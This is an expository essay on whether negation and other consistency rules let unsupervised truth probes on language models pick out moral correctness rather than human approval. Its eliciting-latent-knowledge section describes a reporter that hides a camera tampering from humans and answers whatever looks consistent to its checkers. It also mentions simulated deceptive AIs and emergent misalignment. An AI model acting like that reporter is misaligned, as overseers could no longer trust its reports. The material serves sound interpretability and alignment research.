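# Whether moral consistency constraints can single out correctness rather than approval

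## Correctness, approval and features inside a language model

A truth probe is a small program that reads the internal state of a language model and sorts statements into true and false. Some truth probes learn without examples marked as true or false. They rely on the fact that a claim and its negation have opposite truth values, so whatever inside the model stands for truth should take opposite values on the two. Moral claims seem to obey similar rules. If one act is wrong, so is any act like it in the relevant respects. A change of wording should not change the verdict, and verdicts on particular acts should fit the principles that cover them. These consistency constraints restrict how verdicts may fit together but do not settle which individual verdicts are right. The question is whether they could lead a probe to what is morally correct or would lead it just as readily to what people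 approve of.

Suppose Ana has promised to help her brother move house on Saturday but would now rather go to a concert. A model that processes the claim "It is wrong for Ana to break this promise" might represent at least two properties of it: whether breaking the promise is wrong, and whether people would call it wrong. The two agree on most everyday claims. They differ when people are mistaken, and anyone who thinks slaveholding societies were mistaken about slavery accepts that this happens. A system that predicts human text has an obvious use for the second property, because what people would say about a broken promise helps to predict what they write next, but its use for the first is less obvious.

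### What a probe reads

A language model processes text as tokens (words or pieces of words) in a series of layers. After each layer, it holds a vector, or list of numbers, for each token. Liga, Yu and Magnini (2026) call this vector the hidden state in *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*. The numbers in it are called activations. In a small model such as OLMo-2 1B, the hidden state has 2,048 numbers, so it is a point in a 2,048-dimensional space. A direction in that space is also a list of 2,048 numbers. Multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the products gives a score that measures how far the hidden state lies along the direction.

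A feature is a property of the input that a model represents in its activations, often as a direction. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal workings of neural networks, instead use the word for the structure in activation space itself, and they require that this structure both predict a concept and causally affect how the model expresses it. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, separate the two uses by borrowing a distinction from the philosophy of representation between the vehicle, which is the internal component, and the content, which is the property it represents. They also raise the old problem of what makes a representation one of cats and not of dogs, or of cat-shaped things. Similarly, a direction that scores high on cruelty and low on kindness could represent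 either being wrong or being called wrong, and inspecting the direction will not settle which.

A probe is a small classifier that a researcher trains on activations to read out a feature. The simplest kind, a linear probe, computes

p(x) = σ(w · h(x) + b)

where h(x) is the hidden state for statement x, w is a direction, b is a constant, and σ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Training means finding w and b. In labelled training the researcher supplies the desired output for each example and adjusts w and b until the probe's outputs match. In unlabelled training the researcher supplies only the statements, together with some condition that the outputs must jointly meet.

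In *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) trained six labelled probes on moral text, one for each category of a psychological theory of morality (care and harm, fairness and cheating, and so on). Each probe learned from 32 pairs that matched a moral sentence with a neutral one of similar length and topic. The resulting directions differ between categories, so the model does more than detect moral content, which Reblitz-Richardson calls a low bar. But a probe that separates sentences about harm from neutral sentences does not sort right acts from wrong ones.

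Even when a probe has the right training target, high accuracy shows only that the activations contain information about a property. As Barez and colleagues warn, the probe may be responding to something merely correlated with that property, and the model may never use the information. Moral verdicts have many correlates. In each of 14 models, Liga and colleagues found ten attention heads (components that bring in information from earlier tokens) that change how the model completes sentences such as "Stealing medicine for a dying child is morally". They then tested the same heads on phrases about prudence, etiquette, aesthetics and the quality of evidence. When the prompt contained the word "morally", the heads carried the same share of the effect on moral phrases as on the others (a ratio of 1.00). Without the word, their share was somewhat smaller on moral phrases (0.90). When a prompt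 asked what a phrase was a matter of, the models gave the highest probability to the human annotators' answer in 81 to 92 percent of cases, so they did contain information about which standard was at stake. Still, a direction that changes a moral verdict may represent wrongness, approval or something else, such as "bad by some standard or other".

### Why labels cannot separate the two

Training a supervised probe for moral correctness requires claims that someone has labelled correct or incorrect. *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* (2020) introduced ETHICS, a test set of moral scenarios. For the short scenarios, crowdworkers relabelled one another's examples and the researchers discarded those with low agreement. For the longer ones, the researchers took posts from Reddit, where readers vote on whether the writer behaved badly, and kept posts with at least 100 votes and 95 percent agreement.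 A check with annotators in India found 93.9 percent agreement. These steps make the labels a better record of what people think, but they only compare human verdicts with other human verdicts.

The same holds on a larger scale for the Commonsense Norm Bank, a collection of 1.7 million judgments by crowdworkers. Jiang, Hwang and colleagues trained a model named Delphi on it in *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (2021). Delphi gave the "correct" judgment on unseen examples 92.8 percent of the time, compared with 60.2 percent for the general-purpose model GPT-3, where "correct" means matching the crowdworkers' judgment. Jiang and colleagues state that their aim is descriptive and that they do not endorse the individual judgments.

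Suppose a researcher trains a probe on 1,000 moral claims labelled by majority verdict, and the majority is mistaken about 30 of them. A probe that reads out approval matches all 1,000 labels, while one that reads out correctness matches only 970. Training therefore pushes the probe towards approval wherever the two features differ. To delete the 30 claims, the researcher would first have to know which they are, and a list of them would be another set of human verdicts. Even with a perfect list, both features would match the other 970 labels exactly, so training on them would not favour correctness. Better raters would help by making fewer mistakes, but the same argument applies to whatever mistakes they still make.

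*Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) raises a similar problem for factual claims. A model that imitates human text may reproduce human errors, and a model that learns from human ratings may produce errors that the raters cannot detect. The paper proposes contrast-consistent search (CCS), which trains a probe without labels. CCS uses contrast pairs, each made of two versions of one question completed with opposite answers, and requires the probe to give confident, opposite answers on the two versions. The paper uses a probe trained with labels as the ceiling for CCS. This makes sense for a question such as whether 22 + 59 is 237, because arithmetic settles the answer whatever the raters believe. Moral labels record people's judgments, so a probe trained on them is a ceiling only for agreement with people.

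A constraint that needs no labels therefore looks attractive for morality. The rule that a claim and its negation must receive opposite verdicts doesn't depend on anyone's opinion about promises, so it can't introduce a rater's mistakes about them. Mistakes can still enter through the activations, because the model learned from human text.

### Three kinds of approval

Approval means the moral verdicts that people give or would give. This is a descriptive question that a good enough survey could settle. But surveys can measure quite different things, and how hard it is to distinguish approval from correctness depends on which of these "approval" refers to.

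The narrowest kind of approval is one rater's verdict on one wording. For example, a crowdworker reads that Ana skipped a day of lifting boxes to see a band, and clicks "acceptable". The same worker might have clicked "wrong" if the sentence had mentioned a promise.

The majority verdict pools many raters and takes the side that more than half of them choose. It smooths out careless clicks and keeps whatever prejudices the raters share, a weakness that Jiang and colleagues concede in crowdsourced morality generally. It also depends on who votes. *A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021), a response to Delphi, objected that its creators had advertised judgments from people of every age, gender and background without evidence that their crowdworkers were so varied. (The current version of the Delphi paper has an appendix on the annotators' demographics.)

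A coherent model of approval consists of people's verdicts, revised as little as possible to satisfy the consistency constraints. Suppose 100 people know all the facts about Ana and judge her act under two descriptions. When it is described as "going back on her word to her brother", 75 call it wrong and 25 acceptable. When it is described as "choosing a concert over a day of lifting boxes", 45 call it wrong and 55 acceptable. Both descriptions refer to the same act, so a rule that wording must not matter forbids keeping both majority verdicts. Marking the act wrong under both descriptions overrides 80 of the 200 answers (25 and 55), while marking it acceptable under both overrides 120 (75 and 45). The coherent model therefore marks the act wrong under both. But "as little as possible" needs a stated measure, because the two revisions tie at one change each if we count changed majority verdicts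 instead of overridden answers.

The coherent model might not match the result of any poll, yet it is built entirely from people's verdicts and the constraints. Jiang and colleagues describe something similar when they discuss the philosopher John Rawls's 1951 proposal to gather many people's moral judgments and extract the principles behind them. They write that the method may converge on objective moral truths if these exist, and that if morality is a human construct, it can still yield an "internally consistent picture of the moral commonsense shared by many people". They consider it an advantage that the method is useful either way, but this is a problem for someone building a probe, who cannot tell from the procedure which of the two results they have.

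### What correctness could mean

A moral claim is correct if it is right on whatever account of moral rightness is true. This definition does not assume moral realism, and philosophers of different schools would interpret the question about probes differently.

Metaethical views differ on what it means for a feature inside a language model to track moral correctness. A moral realist holds that moral claims purport to report facts and that some of them are true (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Moral Realism*, 2005), and would ask whether the feature tracks those facts. A constructivist holds that moral truths consist in what agents would agree to under specified conditions of choice (*Constructivism in Metaethics*, in the same encyclopedia), and would ask whether the feature tracks the outcome of that idealised agreement. An expressivist holds that moral judgments express attitudes instead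 of reporting facts, and would ask which attitudes the feature matches and whether to endorse them. The encyclopedia's *Moral Anti-Realism* illustrates expressivism with A. J. Ayer's reading of "Stealing money is wrong" as "Stealing money!!" in a tone of disapproval. An error theorist thinks that moral judgments aim at truth but are never true, so the feature would have to track a property that nothing has. The error theorist would expect a probe to find at most people's belief in that property.

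On another view, goodness is whatever people approve of, so correctness and approval are one property and a probe has nothing to separate. G. E. Moore's open question argument of 1903 gives some reason to doubt this, since one can grant that people would call Ana's act wrong and still sensibly ask whether it is. But the argument shows at most that "wrong" and "what people would call wrong" differ in meaning. They could still be one property, just as water is H2O even though one can sensibly ask whether it is. A defender of the view would also have to choose a kind of approval, and a single click on a single wording is a poor candidate. Constructivists need not identify correctness with the results of any poll, since they seek truths that are independent of our actual judgments, according to a later version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry. It is harder to say whether they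 can also distinguish correctness from a coherent model of approval.

### Eliminating and selecting

A consistency constraint eliminates if it rules out at least one candidate feature, and selects if it rules out all but one.

A toy case has four candidate features and one constraint, which is that a feature must take opposite values on a claim and its denial. The claim is "It is wrong for Ana to break the promise" and the denial is "It is not wrong for Ana to break the promise". In this case, the act is in fact wrong, 80 of 100 people accept the claim, and the other 20 accept the denial.

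| Candidate feature | Value on the claim | Value on the denial | Opposite values? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The statement is morally correct | Yes | No | Passes |
| Most people would accept the statement | Yes | No | Passes |
| The statement is about a moral matter | Yes | Yes | Fails |
| At least one person would accept the statement | Yes | Yes | Fails |

The constraint usefully removes two candidates, but correctness and majority approval both remain. A search without it could easily return the feature "about a moral matter", which is close to what Reblitz-Richardson's probes detect. If the act were instead permissible while 80 people still called it wrong, the first row would become "No" and "Yes", and the second row would stay the same. The two features would then have opposite values in Ana's case, though both would still satisfy the constraint.

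Adding a constraint can only shrink the set of features that satisfy them all or leave it unchanged. Even a long list of constraints will single out correctness only if every rival feature violates at least one of them and correctness violates none. If some moral claims have no determinate answer, for example, a rule that demands a confident verdict on every pair would rule out correctness.

Burns and colleagues base their method on the idea that truth has consistency properties that few other features in a language model are likely to share. These properties can rule out many features, but whether they single out one depends on which candidates a given model represents, and that cannot be settled by logic. If a model represented correctness but not approval, the simple rule in the table would select correctness from among the four. If a model represented approval but not correctness, which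 is at least as easy to imagine in a system that learned to predict human text, the same rule would select approval, and the resulting probe would give the same answers as a correctness probe on every claim that people judge rightly.

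## How truth probes use negation, and why that does not identify truth

Contrast-consistent search uses the negation rule as a training target for a probe. Burns and colleagues designed it for factual questions, but no step depends on the subject, so a researcher could run it unchanged on moral questions. The probe could then pick up any feature that meets the target, and later proofs and experiments have shown that many features besides truth meet it.

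### How contrast-consistent search works

CCS starts from yes-or-no questions with no answers supplied. In the contrast pair for "Are cats mammals?", x+ is the question followed by "Yes", and x− is the question followed by "No". The researcher runs the language model on both texts and records the hidden state at the last token of each, without changing the model.

The two hidden states differ in two main ways. One text ends in "Yes" and the other in "No", and one is true and the other false. A probe that merely detected the last word would obey the negation rule perfectly, with an output of 1 for every "Yes" text and 0 for every "No" text, and it would answer "Yes" to everything. CCS therefore normalises the hidden states first. It subtracts the average of all the "Yes" texts from each "Yes" text, and the average of all the "No" texts from each "No" text. (In practice it also rescales them.)

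Suppose that along some direction a text scores 4 if it ends in "Yes" and 0 if it ends in "No", plus 1 if it is true. For the questions "Are cats mammals?" and "Are trout mammals?", the "Yes" texts score 5 and 4, with an average of 4.5, and the "No" texts score 0 and 1, with an average of 0.5. Subtracting each group's average from its scores gives 0.5 and −0.5 for the cat pair, and −0.5 and 0.5 for the trout pair. This removes the effect of the last word and leaves the effect of truth. But the arithmetic would be identical if the extra point went to texts that most people accept.

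The probe then converts each normalised hidden state into a number p between 0 and 1. Training looks for the direction and constant that make the sum of two penalties, averaged over all the pairs, as small as possible:

consistency penalty = [p(x+) − (1 − p(x−))]²

confidence penalty = min{p(x+), p(x−)}²

Suppose the probe gives 0.9 to "Are cats mammals? Yes" and 0.2 to "Are cats mammals? No". The two numbers should add up to 1 but add up to 1.1, so the consistency penalty is [0.9 − (1 − 0.2)]² = 0.1² = 0.01. The confidence penalty is the square of the smaller number, 0.2² = 0.04. The loss is the sum of the two penalties, which is 0.05 for this pair.

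Both penalties are needed, because a probe can bring either one to 0 by giving every text the same score. A probe that gave 0.5 to every text would have a consistency penalty of 0 and a confidence penalty of 0.25. A probe that gave 0 to every text would have a consistency penalty of 1 and a confidence penalty of 0.

After training, p(x+) and 1 − p(x−) are two estimates of the probability that the answer is "Yes", and CCS averages them. In the example the average is (0.9 + 0.8)/2 = 0.85, which is above 0.5, so CCS predicts "Yes".

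The loss does not determine which end of the scale means "true". If the probe had given 0.2 to the "Yes" text and 0.9 to the "No" text, the loss would still be 0.05, but the answer would be "No". Burns and colleagues tried both readings when they measured accuracy and kept the better one, so a CCS probe cannot score below 50 percent. They also describe a way to choose between the readings without labels. If the probe puts statements A and B on opposite sides, one should be true and the other false, so "A and B" should be false and "A or B" should be true. The false side is then the one where the probe puts "A and B". This works only if the feature the probe found also obeys the rules for "and" and "or".

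### The results of 2022

Burns and colleagues tested CCS on six language models and ten datasets, including film reviews to classify as positive or negative, news articles to sort by topic, and yes-or-no questions about a passage. They left one model out of the averages because it had been trained on nine of the ten datasets. Across the other five models, CCS was right 71.2 percent of the time, compared with 67.2 percent for asking the models directly and correcting for bias towards one answer, and 83.7 percent for a probe trained with labels. CCS was also about half as sensitive to prompt wording as asking directly.

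One result seemed to show that CCS could find something other than the model's output. Burns and colleagues placed a list of absurd answers before each question (for instance, that the 1992 Olympics were held on the moon), hoping the models would imitate them. This made little difference for most models, but the accuracy of UnifiedQA's direct answers fell from 80.4 to 70.9 percent, while that of CCS rose slightly, from 82.1 to 83.8 percent. However, a list of correct answers had much the same effect on the models, so the added text may have disrupted UnifiedQA without prompting it to imitate falsehoods.

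These results are good evidence that a method without labels can find useful features, which was far from obvious in 2022, but they are poor evidence about whether the feature represents truth or human opinion. The right answer and the answer people would give hardly ever differ when the question is whether a film review is positive.

### Why the loss permits any set of answers

Burns and colleagues expected few features other than truth to satisfy the consistency conditions. But Farquhar, Varma and colleagues proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023) that the loss alone does not rule out any set of answers.

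Their first theorem concerns any rule h that assigns 1 or 0 to each question. The rule may be sensible or absurd. Define a probe that outputs h on the "Yes" text and the reverse on the "No" text:

p(x+) = h and p(x−) = 1 − h

The consistency penalty is then [h − (1 − (1 − h))]² = 0. The confidence penalty, min{h, 1 − h}², is also 0 because h is either 0 or 1. The loss is therefore 0, which is the lowest possible value because both penalties are squares. The final answer is the average of h and 1 − (1 − h), which is h. So for every way of answering the questions, there is a probe that gives exactly those answers and has the lowest possible loss.

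Ten yes-or-no moral questions, such as "Is it wrong for Ana to break this promise?", can be answered in 1,024 ways. One set of answers is correct throughout (if each question has a determinate answer), one matches the majority verdict throughout, one is wrong throughout, and most look random. For each of the 1,024 sets, there is a probe that gives those answers with zero loss.

The proof also shows how a probe can satisfy the negation rule while tracking a feature other than truth. A probe that detected whether the statement is about a moral matter would give both texts the same output and break the rule. But a probe could output 1 for a moral question followed by "Yes" and 0 for one followed by "No", and do the reverse for non-moral questions. It would then sort questions by subject and still have zero loss. The negation rule rules out the feature only if the probe has to detect the same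 property in both texts, which the CCS loss does not require.

The second theorem extends the result to probes whose outputs lie between 0 and 1. Farquhar and colleagues take any probe and any desired set of answers, and flip the probe's outputs (replacing each p with 1 − p) on the questions where its answer differs from the desired one. The flipped probe gives the desired answers and has the same loss as the original probe. For this they need a corrected confidence penalty, because the original penalty is low when an output is near 0 but not when one is near 1. Flipping p(x+) = 0.9 and p(x−) = 0.2 gives 0.1 and 0.8, which changes the original penalty from 0.04 to 0.01. The corrected version takes the smallest of p(x+), p(x−), 1 − p(x+) and 1 − p(x−), which is 0.1 both before and after the flip.

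Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that the theorems show only that such probes exist as mathematical functions, not that a linear probe can compute them from a given model's activations or that training would arrive at them. Burns and colleagues' claim was also about the features in a language model, which are far fewer than all possible functions. The theorems do refute the idea that a low loss is itself a reason to believe that a probe has found truth. When several probes fit equally well, which one training reaches depends on the model, the prompt and the training procedure, and no theory guarantees that these favour truth.

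Levinstein and Herrmann reach a similar conclusion from probability theory in *Still no Lie Detector for LLMs* (2023). The probability that a sentence is true and commonly believed, plus the probability that it is false or not commonly believed, equals 1. The same holds for any property that a sentence can have or lack, so a probe could be coherent while tracking "true and commonly believed" or "believed by most people". Levinstein and Herrmann argue that checking all the axioms of probability would rule out some properties but come nowhere near isolating truth.

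The two examples are not equally strong. A claim that is true but that few people believe is not "true and commonly believed", and neither is its negation, which is false. A probe that tested both texts for this property would output 0 for each and incur a consistency penalty of 1. It could avoid the penalty only by reporting one property on the plain sentence and the complementary property on the negated one, as in the first theorem. "Believed by most people" does not require this. If everyone takes one side or the other and there is no tie, most people accept either the claim or its negation and never both, so a probe that reports majority belief for each text has zero loss. Majority belief, the rival that matters most in the moral case, is therefore one of the easiest to fit to the rule.

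### What the probes found in practice

Farquhar and colleagues planted rival features in the text to see which features CCS finds in real activations. They ran CCS alongside two methods that also use no labels but have no consistency penalty: principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction along which a set of points varies most, and k-means, which sorts points into clusters. Most of the results below come from Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model.

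In one experiment, each contrast pair was a film review completed once with "positive" and once with "negative". Farquhar and colleagues then added "Banana" to the end of both texts for a random half of the reviews, and "Shed" for the other half. CCS, PCA and k-means all classified the reviews well on the original texts, but their accuracy fell to 50 percent, which is chance, on the altered ones. PCA and k-means sorted the pairs by the added word instead. A substantial number of the 50 CCS probes, which differed only in their random starting values, did the same with 100 percent accuracy.

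Since both texts in a pair end in the same word, a probe that detected only "Banana" would output 1 for both and have a high loss. The probes that sorted by the planted word must have given a higher output for "positive" than for "negative" before one word and the reverse before the other. This is the construction from the first theorem, and a linear probe on a real model's activations could implement it.

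Few real datasets contain anything as crude as Banana and Shed. Opinions are more common, so another experiment introduced a character named Alice. The prompt described her as an expert whose answers everyone copies, then gave her opinion of the review, chosen at random as positive or negative. CCS, PCA and k-means all predicted Alice's opinion accurately and failed to predict the sentiment of the review. A probe trained with labels could predict the sentiment, so the activations still contained it. Getting a similarly clear result with T5-FLAN-XXL, a model further trained to follow instructions, required repeating Alice's opinion several times.

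Farquhar and colleagues point out that the probe may have detected only whether the word in Alice's opinion ("positive" or "negative") matched the word at the end of the text. This would give the same results whether or not the model represented Alice as having beliefs. The same ambiguity would arise if a prompt mentioned what the neighbours thought of Ana's decision and a probe then returned the neighbours' verdict.

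A further experiment left out the statement of Alice's opinion about the final text. The task was to choose the topic of a short text from two options. In the worked examples at the start of the prompt, Alice answered correctly except when the topic was a company, where she gave the wrong answer because she disliked capitalism. Almost half of the CCS probes gave Alice's wrong answer when the final text was about a company, yet performed well on other topics. Approval is similar, since a community may be right about most moral questions and wrong about one kind. But this result was the least uniform of the three. The remaining CCS probes answered correctly about companies, PCA and k-means mostly did too, and accuracy on T5-FLAN-XXL stayed high throughout. So an unlabelled probe can learn a mostly correct viewpoint instead of the truth, though it does not always do so.

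Probe accuracy can shift even when nobody plants a feature. On TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, the probes were more accurate on Chinchilla when the prompt included an instruction to interpret each question literally and avoid common myths. If the probes had found the model's representation of truth, their accuracy should not have depended on that instruction.

These experiments suggest that the methods return whichever feature is most prominent in the activations. The comparison with PCA supports this. Burns and colleagues applied PCA to the differences between the two hidden states in each pair and obtained 70.1 percent accuracy, against 71.2 percent for CCS. Farquhar and colleagues found that in every case they tested, CCS and PCA gave the same answer more often than independent methods of the same accuracy would. Together with the nearly equal accuracies, this agreement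 suggests that CCS gets most of its accuracy from the contrast pairs and little from the consistency penalty. The agreement alone would be weaker evidence, because it could arise just from some questions being easy for any method.

Burns and colleagues interpreted the success of PCA as a sign that truth is salient in language models, and they may well be right about their datasets. Their interpretation is compatible with PCA returning whichever feature is most salient, because that feature may be truth. On moral questions, PCA would return correctness only if correctness were more salient than approval.

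Levinstein and Herrmann found that CCS could fail even without a planted distraction. They ran it on LLaMA 30B with simple statements about science and companies, paired with their negations. The probes reached a low loss, between 0.002 and 0.004 for the linear ones, but their accuracy ranged from 50 to 57 percent. Some of the more complex probes had learned to detect which sentence contained the negation, which normalisation should prevent. The experiment shows that a probe can satisfy the negation rule almost perfectly and still be nearly useless for telling true statements from false ones, though it used late layers of one model, and other layers might have done better.

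### How many features resemble truth

Collin Burns, one of the authors of the CCS paper, had foreseen a version of this problem. In 2022 he guessed that the language models of the time represented something like "what a human would say is true" and no separate feature for truth. He expected a future model with superhuman knowledge to represent both, in which case CCS might find the wrong one. His case for optimism rests on four hypotheses:

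1. The model will consistently represent only a small number of truth-like features. It may help the model to represent whether a claim is true and whether a human would think so, but it would rarely help to represent whether Bill Gates in particular would think so, unless the prompt asked about him.
2. Researchers can find all of these features. They could use CCS to find one, then search for another that also has a low loss but is uncorrelated with the first, and so on.
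3. One of the features will be whether the claim is actually true.
4. Researchers can pick out that feature from the short list without labels.

Burns measures the remaining task in bits. One bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question, and it can halve a list of candidates. Choosing between "what the model believes" and "what a human would say" takes one bit. He usually imagined that one to three bits would remain, or two to eight candidates, and he thought that even ten bits, or 1,024 candidates, would not make the problem very different.

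To supply the last bit of information, Burns proposed asking questions so hard that only the superhuman model could answer them. The feature for what a human would say should then be near 50 percent, because people do not know the answers, while the feature for the model's belief should give a confident answer. A model might also represent what a deceptive AI would say, and that feature would also give confident answers. Burns suggested that a simulated deceiver has to keep track of when it is lying, so its lies should be easier to predict from its own representations than from those of an honest speaker. He presented both proposals as rough sketches.

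Farquhar and colleagues dispute the first hypothesis. Representing superstitions and the beliefs of different political groups, cultures and famous people helps a model predict text from the internet, and a language model can represent a great many features. They expect that further consistency conditions would remove distractions such as Banana and Shed but would still admit the beliefs of simulated agents, which can satisfy the same conditions. This prediction also covers methods that use more than negation, such as internal coherence maximization (ICM), which labels a whole dataset so that the labels predict one another and obey simple logical rules.

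The disagreement is partly about how many viewpoints a model represents at once. Burns could accept that a model can simulate thousands of viewpoints and still hold that only a few are active on an ordinary question. Farquhar and colleagues have shown that a prompt can make another viewpoint, or something that correlates with it, more salient than the right answer, but not that ordinary prompts activate many viewpoints at once. When they tried statements that implied a political stance with mistaken beliefs, the probes were inconsistent and inaccurate and did not clearly follow the stance.

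For moral claims, the number of candidates may matter less than whether the third hypothesis holds. Narrowing the list to two does not help if those two are majority approval and a coherent model of approval. A feature for factual truth helps a model predict text whenever the facts affect what people write, as when a writer reports an experiment, but a feature for moral correctness has no obvious use in predicting text. The fourth hypothesis would also need a moral counterpart to questions that only a superhuman model can answer.

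### A reporter that learns to look consistent

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) described a similar rivalry before CCS existed. Its example is an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. One part of the system, the predictor, predicts what the security camera will show if the system takes certain actions. Another part, the reporter, uses the predictor's internal state to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" A thief might take the diamond and tamper with the camera so that it still shows a diamond. The predictor must account for the tampering to predict the picture correctly, but a person watching the video would notice nothing.

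Christiano and colleagues compare two reporters that training might produce. The direct translator puts what the predictor represents about the diamond into human terms, so it answers "No". The human simulator works out what a person would believe after seeing the video, so it answers "Yes". They give the same answers whenever people judge a training case correctly. If people mislabel some cases, the human simulator fits the labels better, just as a probe for approval fits mistaken majority labels better than a probe for correctness does.

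One of their proposals is to penalise inconsistencies across inputs. Suppose two break-ins are almost identical, but the tampering leaves a visible trace in only one. A human simulator reports tampering only in that one, so anyone who compares the two answers has grounds for suspicion. The inconsistency arises because the simulator treats each input separately. If training compares many randomly chosen inputs, a dishonest reporter has to keep its answers consistent across an enormous number of combinations. Answering honestly might then take the least computation, and training that rewards using less computation would favour it.

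Christiano and colleagues give the counterexample of a reporter that stops copying human beliefs case by case and instead gives whatever answers look consistent to the people running the checks. They suspect that such a strategy always exists, since otherwise the consistency checks would determine the truth on their own. They also think the strategy could require little computation. The amount depends mainly on how people reason, whereas direct translation requires more computation as the predictor gets more complex, so with a complex enough predictor, looking consistent could be easier. They call this argument "very far from watertight" and allow that some consistency check might give honest answers a large computational advantage.

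In the moral case, the two descriptions of Ana's act drew opposite majorities, so a reporter that copies the majority each time contradicts itself and would be penalized for inconsistency. It could then avoid the penalty by reporting what is correct, but it could also do so by following a coherent model of approval.

The vault case is more hopeful than the moral case in two respects. The predictor must represent the tampering in some form to predict the video, so the direct translator has something to translate. Christiano and colleagues also consider only plain questions about the physical world, which they describe as not "philosophically fraught". Neither condition clearly holds for moral claims.

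### Evidence from newer models

Later research gives some support to the idea that language models have a stable feature for truth, although it used probes trained on labels. Levinstein and Herrmann had also trained labelled probes on plain statements and tested them on negated ones, and five of the six did worse than chance. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, attribute such failures to the language model rather than the probe. They trained probes on plain statements about six topics, such as cities and chemical symbols, and tested them on the negations. The probes failed on all six topics in Llama-2-7B, but succeeded on four in Llama-3.1-8B and all six in the most capable model, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. On Llama-3.1-8B, the probes also worked on statements joined by "and" or "or".

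Success here means only that the probe ranked true statements above false ones more often than chance. Still, the trend suggests that more capable models more reliably represent truth in a way that is consistent with logic, which removes one practical obstacle to methods like CCS. It does little to answer the conceptual objection, because informed people also believe the truths about cities and chemical symbols, so a feature for informed belief would carry over to negations in the same way.

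Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) test truth against opinion more directly in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*. They had Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 3 8B play 15 historical characters, such as Charles Darwin. They then applied a truth probe to false claims that the character would have accepted, such as that light travels through an aether. On their scale, the average false statement scores 0 and the average true statement scores 1. Training Llama on 300 answers in character made it play the roles convincingly but raised the score of these claims by only 0.05. For Qwen the increase was 0.04.

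Sturgeon and colleagues also looked for the direction that separates false claims the character would have accepted from those he would have rejected. In Llama, it was almost exactly perpendicular to the truth direction. So a model can represent "Darwin would agree" and "this is true" separately, and playing Darwin hardly changes how it represents truth. This favours Burns, since one worry was that the two might be impossible to separate.

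Other kinds of training had larger effects. A more intensive method of character training raised the scores by 0.12 on Llama. The largest shift came from emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on a narrow set of harmful examples begins to behave badly in general. After Llama was trained on bad medical advice, scores rose by 0.28 for false statements that denied historical atrocities or endorsed the people responsible, although the training had nothing to do with history. The training also turned the truth direction well away from its original position, so a probe fitted beforehand could give wrong results afterwards. Some of the statements whose scores changed most were close to moral judgments.

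The experiment separates one character's opinions from the modern consensus, but it does not separate that consensus from truth. The probe learned from statements that people today label true or false, and a feature for what well-informed people now believe would fit those labels equally well. Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge that their probes may track something like coherence or likelihood instead of belief. Because the probes were trained on labels, the results also cannot show which feature an unlabelled search would find. In the moral case, it is easier to rule out that a probe tracks the verdicts of Darwin's contemporaries than that it tracks the considered opinion of the people who write the labels.

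## Negation and logical rules for moral claims

The word "not" can go in two places in a moral claim. "It is not wrong for Ana to go to the concert" denies that going is wrong, while "It is wrong for Ana not to go to the concert" means that staying away is wrong. The negation rule covers only a claim and its denial, so a researcher writing moral contrast pairs has to put "not" before "wrong". Otherwise, the rule penalises a probe for giving correct answers.

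### Obligatory, permissible and forbidden

Deontic logic studies how claims about obligation and permission follow from one another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* (2006) describes a traditional scheme that takes one notion as basic and defines the others from it. If "obligatory" is basic, then an act is

- forbidden if refraining from it is obligatory,
- permissible if refraining from it is not obligatory, and
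- optional, or merely permissible, if neither doing it nor refraining from it is obligatory.

If "wrong" means forbidden, "it is not wrong to do A" means that A is permissible, while "it is wrong not to do A" means that A is obligatory. Most of what people do is permissible but not obligatory. For example, Ana may wear a red coat to the concert or leave it at home.

On the traditional view, every act is exactly one of obligatory, optional or forbidden. This holds only if obligations cannot conflict. Suppose someone promises Jones to meet him today and promises Smith not to meet Jones today. If both promises bind, it is wrong to meet Jones and also wrong not to meet him. Some philosophers deny that such dilemmas are real, because one obligation usually overrides the other, as when a parent misses a lunch appointment to take a choking child to hospital. That reply is less convincing when two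 promises carry equal weight.

### A badly built contrast pair

Suppose a researcher pairs "It is wrong for Ana to wear a red coat" with "It is wrong for Ana not to wear a red coat". Both statements are false, so the correct outputs are (0, 0). The consistency penalty in the CCS loss is [0 − (1 − 0)]² = 1 and the confidence penalty is 0, for a loss of 1. If the pair instead described a true dilemma, both statements would be true, so the correct outputs would be (1, 1), each penalty would be 1, and the loss would be 2.

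| Status of the act | "Wrong to do" | "Wrong not to do" | Loss for this pair | "Not wrong to do" | Loss for "wrong" and "not wrong" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obligatory | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Merely permissible | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Forbidden | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Dilemma | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

With the bad pair, training pushes the probe away from the correct answers. If half the acts in a dataset are merely permissible and there are no dilemmas, a probe with the correct outputs has an average loss of 0.5. A probe that ignores its input and gives 0.4 to every text has a loss of 0.2 (0.04 for consistency plus 0.16 for confidence). This second probe has the lower loss whenever more than a fifth of the acts are merely permissible.

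Majority opinion would do equally badly, because most people would call neither option wrong. The features that do well are comparisons, such as which option people like less. That question nearly always has an answer, even when the options are two colours of coat.

Pairing "wrong" with "not wrong" removes the problem. Exactly one of the two is true of any act, so the correct outputs have a loss of 0. The usual CCS format already does this, because "Yes" and "No" after "Is it wrong for Ana to wear a red coat?" contradict each other. To distinguish obligatory acts from merely permissible ones, the researcher needs a second question, "Is it wrong for Ana not to wear a red coat?", with its own "Yes" and "No". Anyone who rejects moral dilemmas can also require that the outputs for "wrong to do" and "wrong not to do" sum to at most 1, which allows (0, 0) but excludes (1, 1).

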